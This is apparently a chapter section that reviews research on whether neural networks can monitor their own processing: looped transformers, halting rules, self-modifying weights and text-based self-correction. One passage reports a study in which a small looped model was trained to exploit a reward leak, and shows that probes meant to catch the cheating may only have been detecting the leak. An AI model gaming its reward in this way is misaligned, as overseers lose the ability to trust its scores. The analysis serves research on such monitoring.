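Several of the designed monitors sent no assessment back to the network they monitored. Designers can also add a return path without a monitor. The network then receives its own earlier results, but any ability to assess them has to come from training. The path can return the network's hidden state (its activations), changes to its connection strengths, or text it has written. All of these loops also give the network more computation, so a higher score doesn't show that it has begun to monitor itself.

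### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, go back to the Universal Transformer (Dehghani et al., 2018), which applies one layer repeatedly. Newer models usually repeat a whole stack of layers. For example, the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice (Raschka, 2026). It does about as much computation as a 44-layer network but stores only about half as many layer weights.

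Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into a representation e, four shared layers repeatedly update a state s, and two final layers turn the last state into next-token probabilities. The update is

s(i) = R(e, s(i − 1))

Here R stands for the four shared layers and i counts the loops. The state starts as random numbers. With 32 loops, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers randomly varied the number of loops during training so that the model could later run with few or many.

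A network can have a loop and not use it. In one failed training run, the network learned early on to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. The researchers then changed how the layers rescale their activations and slowed the training, and the next run succeeded. The network's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from zero with one loop to about 35% with 32. On a test of common sense, accuracy levelled off after about eight loops.

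Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of the model that goes through the shared layers only once. After training on the same amount of text, the looped model solved 9.0% of the mathematics problems and the single-pass version solved 1.8%. Both have the same number of parameters, but the looped model does far more computation per token, so its higher score may come from the extra computation rather than from the loop itself.

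Studies that give looped and plain networks equal computation have mixed results. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that looping improved prediction about a third as much as doubling the number of layers did, but gave no improvement over a plain network allowed equal computation. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) compares networks trained to run six layers four times, twelve layers twice or 24 layers once. When each network was run for 32 loops, the scores were 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490, but 32 loops is eight times what the first network had trained for and 32 times what the last one had. When the researchers extended every network by the same factor, they could no longer detect a difference on one of their tasks, though with six training runs per design they could have detected only a large one.

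Other results favour loops. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, SMELT, which made looped networks narrower to compensate for the repeated layers and added parameters elsewhere. It estimated that these networks needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Loops may help most in deep, narrow networks. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) traded width for depth while keeping the number of parameters roughly fixed. At the smaller of two sizes, the plain transformer predicted best with 24 layers and was worse with 64. One looped design had a lower prediction error than the plain transformer, by 0.003 at 16 layers and 0.073 at 64.

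All these experiments measure prediction or task performance. They are relevant to the resources depth requires, but they provide little evidence about whether later loops assess the results of earlier ones.

Loops may already be in wide use. In September 2026, news reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the worry that people can't read the reasoning of such models. That worry is about how well people can monitor a model, and a model could reason entirely in its hidden state without tracking how well its reasoning is going.

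### Learning when to stop

Some looped networks learn how long to run. In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability after every step, and the network stops working on that token when the sum passes a threshold. If the threshold is just under 1 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the sums are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, so the network stops after the third step. It then averages the three states with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and the remaining 0.5. Training adds a small penalty for each step, called a ponder cost, so another step is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

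The halting function has the form of monitoring with control, because it reads the network's own state and stops its processing. It is also an explicit self-reference structure, because designers added it to do this.

It is less clear what the function assesses. It could learn that numbers need four steps and the word "the" needs one, which is knowledge about text. Researchers could test this by leaving the text unchanged and disturbing the state after the second step, so that the calculation goes wrong. If the network then ran for longer, it would be responding to its own processing, whereas if it stopped on schedule, it would probably be following the type of token. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) instead uses tasks in which researchers can set the difficulty of individual tokens. This can reveal whether extra loops go to harder tokens, but difficulty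 is a property of the task, so even a perfect match would not show whether the network is assessing its own processing.

The timing of the decision also affects whether a model can monitor its own loop. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that Raschka explains, a small router decides how many times each token goes through the shared layers. In one version, the router assigns one, two or three passes before the loop starts, so it can't be monitoring the loop. In the other version, the router chooses again at every step which tokens continue, so it could respond to how the processing has gone. Ouro, the looped model in which Chen and colleagues varied the number of loops, has a learned exit gate. According to Raschka, however, the released software runs every pass before picking the one that supplies the output, so the gate doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

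Geiping and colleagues used a stopping rule that needs no training. After each loop, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The model stopped looping when the divergence fell below 0.0005. If the probabilities of two possible tokens change from 60% and 40% to 70% and 30%, the divergence is about 0.02 and the loop continues. If they then change to 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.0002 and the loop stops. The model averaged 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation test only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

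The rule detects whether an answer has settled, not whether it is right. A model stops just as promptly when it settles on the wrong token, or on a 50% probability for each of two tokens. The researchers wrote the rule, much as IBM's engineers wrote Watson's rule for buzzing. The network and the rule together monitor and control a process, but the network never receives the assessment.

It is hard to judge from the hidden state even whether a network has settled. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* reports that when a network runs for more loops than it was trained for, the direction of its state changes less and less while its size keeps growing, so the state can seem settled when the predictions are not stable. The study recommends basing a stopping rule on the outputs, or training with a varying number of loops, which made stability in the state coincide with stability in the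 predictions. Some newer designs avoid the problem by leaving out learned halting. For example, the model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) is trained only on its final output, and the user chooses the number of steps.

### Carrying the state to the next token

A written token doesn't record how sure the model was of it, so some designs also send the hidden state forward. The full-bandwidth transformer, which Raschka describes, combines the last layer's state from the previous token with the new token before the next pass. The bottom layers could then receive information about the model's uncertainty. In an August 2026 experiment, a 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

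The boldest claim about such a loop is that it produces metacognition without any training. Aviss (2025), in *State Stream Transformer (SST)*, modified Llama 3.1 8B so that every layer mixes a little of its previous output into its current state:

h′ = (1 − α) · h + α · norm(C)

Here h is the current state, C is the layer's stored output, norm rescales it, and α sets how much is mixed in, usually about 2.7%. The model could also run several times on one token before moving to the next. It kept the connection strengths Meta had released.

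Aviss gave the model a prompt saying that it was highly experimental, that its training patterns told lies, and that it should work out how its mind felt. At an α of 1.3%, with no extra runs, the text began to repeat itself, and the model ended by writing that it was getting a little confused. Aviss took this as a sign that the model was aware of its own state. As a control, Aviss forced similar repetitions on the unmodified model, which did not comment on them.

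This is weak evidence. The prompt invites talk of confusion, and the unmodified model also wrote about disorientation and being lost in uncertainty, only more fluently. The modified model can read the stutter in its own text, as any outside reader can, so commenting on it doesn't require privileged access. The control partly addresses this, but forced repetitions may differ from those the modified model produces. The conclusion also rests on Aviss's reading of a few sample outputs, without a test the model could get right or wrong, such as rating its confidence or identifying an injected state.

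In another example, the models counted the letter R in "strawberry". The unmodified model answered two. The modified model listed one R for the letter S and one for each actual R, four in total, but then gave the correct answer of three. Aviss suggests that it corrected the error internally, but it may equally have answered without using its list. With more runs per token, it answered four.

The benchmark scores have a different problem. The modified model reached 89.0% on school mathematics and 91.0% on science questions, but only after Aviss had retried every wrong answer with more runs per token. The error counts imply first-round scores of about 83.0% and 86.3%. The unmodified model scored 84.5% on mathematics, in Meta's own test with worked examples in the prompt, and 86.9% on science. So the whole gain came from second attempts, and Aviss used the answer key to choose which questions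 got one. A self-monitoring model would have to work out for itself which answers to reconsider.

Aviss (2026), in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, ran a better-controlled experiment and described the benefit as extra capacity for reasoning. Aviss added the loop to Gemma 3 27B, let training set the size of the mixture in each layer, and gave a plain copy of Gemma the same extra training. On 198 difficult science questions, the plain copy got 46.0% right and the looped model 61.1%. The higher figure again depends on the answer key, because it counts every question that the looped model got right with one, two, three or four passes per token. These are the scores when every question got the same number of passes:

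| Model | Passes per token | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 1 | 46.0% |
| Looped | 1 | 55.1% |
| Looped | 2 | 47.0% |
| Looped | 3 | 47.5% |
| Looped | 4 | 42.9% |

Going from one pass to four turned 36 of 109 right answers into wrong ones and only 12 of 89 wrong answers into right ones. A model that monitored itself well would have kept most of those 36 right answers. Aviss notes that this model cannot signal that it has finished, so someone else has to set the number of passes. Even its lead with one pass is uncertain. It scored 51.0% in another one-pass run that differed only in how the hardware grouped the questions, and 36 of the 198 results changed.

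The model may nevertheless contain useful information about its own processing. Aviss trained a probe on the model's state at the first token of the answer, and the probe could predict whether the answer would stay the same through further passes. So far, only the person using the probe learns this. If the model used the same signal to decide when to stop, it would be a good candidate for monitoring with control.

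### Why probes of a loop need input-only controls

A looped model has a state after every loop, so researchers can train a probe on each state to look for the point where the model represents something about its own behavior. *When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, 2026) shows that this method can mislead. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to earn the reward. A monitor would need to detect when the model was exploiting the leak.

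Probes did this perfectly at every loop (AUROC 1.0). But probes of the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes given only the input representations, before any loop had run. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The probes could therefore have succeeded just by detecting the leak, though without these controls their scores would have looked like evidence that the looped network kept track of its own cheating.

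Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in two studies of ordinary language models. To provide evidence of self-monitoring, a probe later in the model must outperform one that sees only the input. Even that isn't sufficient, because a few layers of processing can make a fact about the input easier to read. Fatima tested one tiny model and one kind of exploit, and identifies three other kinds for which probes at particular loops should reveal more than the input does.

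Loops can build up information that is not readable at the start. *Inside the Loop* (2026) describes a network that ran four layers eight times and was trained to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In one trained network, probes could read the first link from layer 8, the second from layer 12 and the third from layer 16, counting each repeat of a layer separately. Probes of an untrained network did no better than chance. However, this information is first-order. It represents how far along the chain the network has got, not how likely it is to have followed a wrong link.

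No published study appears to have compared a looped model with a plain model of the same size on tests of confidence or introspection. Geiping and colleagues and Aviss both trained plain counterparts but compared them on task scores. Chen and colleagues ran an injection test on looped models, but they varied the number of loops within each model and had no plain model for comparison.

### Networks that change their own weights

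A hidden state disappears when a conversation ends, and it leaves the network's connection strengths, or weights, unchanged. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber went further and proposed a recurrent network that could read and change all its own weights. Some of its outputs would select a connection and look up its weight, and others would alter it. The network could then change how it learned, and also how it made those changes. Schmidhuber called a version of this network "introspective". The proposal was mainly theoretical, since such networks required too much computation to train at a useful size.

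Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a practical version in 2022, in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*. One table of weights, W, does everything. Leaving out some rescaling, each input x produces four things:

(y, k, q, β) = W · x

The first, y, is the ordinary output. The other three determine how W changes:

W′ = W + β · (W · q − W · k) · kᵀ

The key k selects an association stored in W, and W · k is the value W currently returns for it. The update moves this value toward W · q, and β sets how far. Suppose W returns 2 for k and 5 for q, β is 0.5 and k has length 1. After the update, W returns 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 3.5 for k. Because W also produces k, q and β, each update changes how W will modify itself next. Ordinary training sets only the starting values of W.

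This is self-reference in a strong sense, since the network reads part of its own contents and rewrites it. It is less obviously metacognition, because the difference W · q − W · k compares two stored values, and neither has to represent how well the network is doing. Irie and colleagues showed that the network could learn to classify new kinds of image from a few labelled examples and adapt to changing tasks. To do this well, it might have learned to make larger changes after its own mistakes, which would be a form of monitoring and control. The published tests measured how well the network learned, but researchers could also check whether β rises after wrong answers when the image and its label stay the same.

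Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025), which describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds, some inside others. In a transformer, for example, attention adapts to each new token, while the weights change only during training. Their Hope architecture adds speeds in between. It combines a memory that modifies itself, which they call self-referential, with a series of blocks that update at different rates. They tested Hope mainly on text prediction, common-sense questions and long documents.

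Nested optimisation is different from self-representation. Suppose a fast process memorises names during a conversation, and a slow process adjusts how quickly the fast one learns. If doubling that speed reduces errors during training, the slow process will double it. The system then learns better, but nothing in it need represent that the old speed was too low or that it has just forgotten a name. "Nested" describes which updates happen inside which others. A second-order representation has to be about a first-order one, and the slow process can change the fast one without representing anything about it.

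Each level does respond to its own errors, changing in proportion to the gap between what it predicted and what came next. If that is enough for metacognition, every neural network has it during training, even the simplest image classifier. The gap is also known only after the right answer arrives. A student who changes her answer because the teacher marked it wrong has learned something, but she hasn't shown that she could tell it was wrong on her own.

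### Loops that run through text

A language model can review its own work without new connections if someone prompts it to. A typical reflection prompt tells the model to look for mistakes in its answer and write a better one. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which such prompts improved reasoning. They also cite a framework in which the model judges whether a solution is correct, finds the faulty step and explains what went wrong.

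In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that much of this apparent success depended on using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics. Without it, GPT-3.5's score fell to 75.1%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. The State Stream Transformer's first benchmark results have the same flaw, because its developers used the answer key to select which answers to revise.

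A model that revises its answers needs to monitor them accurately, because a good model has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then reviews its answers. If it fixes a quarter of the wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the right ones, it gains 5 and loses 8. Its score falls to 77, even though it was more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

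Newer models do better, largely because of training. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a Gemini model to improve on its first attempt. Before the training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%; afterwards, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. Reasoning models now check their work as part of their ordinary output. In Raschka's example, a model looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, goes back and arrives at 3 and 7.

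The model in this example completes a loop of monitoring and control by assessing its own result and changing its approach. But it assesses the result by multiplying 5 by 5, which it could do equally well for someone else's answer, so the check doesn't depend on access to its own processing.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Ken Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct their own errors as readily as a user's. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own partly written answer or in a message from the user. Fourteen open models without reasoning training often corrected the user's error but continued past their own, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5% on Tsui's measure. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could evidently recognise their mistakes but tended not to check for them. Tsui suggests that the blind spot comes from training text, in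 which people rarely make an error and then correct it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for recovering from errors.

More reflection can also do harm. Liu and colleagues describe work in which reasoning models strengthened their own errors and biases by reflecting on them badly, then stated false claims with high confidence. Models also commonly repeat the same faulty argument or give a final answer that contradicts their reasoning. In such contradictory cases, the written review may have had no influence on the answer.

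Agent frameworks make the review a separate stage. Meta-R1, which Haonan Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows Nelson and Narens and divides the work between an object level that reasons and a meta level that plans the approach, steps in when the reasoning goes wrong and decides when to stop. Dong and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods by up to 27.3% on three benchmarks and used fewer tokens than the same models without it. Meta-R1 has the dedicated monitor and return path that the built-in view requires, but they are in the agent's software rather than in the network.

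Higher scores alone don't show whether the monitoring caused them, because the meta-level also contributes plans and computation. As with an added monitor, researchers could check this by replacing the meta-level's comments with its comments on a different problem. Liu and colleagues also cite a stricter standard proposed by Fleig-Goldstein, under which a model must maintain its performance by changing strategy when a task's constraints change and its old strategy would fail. An agent that reflects at every fifth step, whatever has happened, would not meet this standard.
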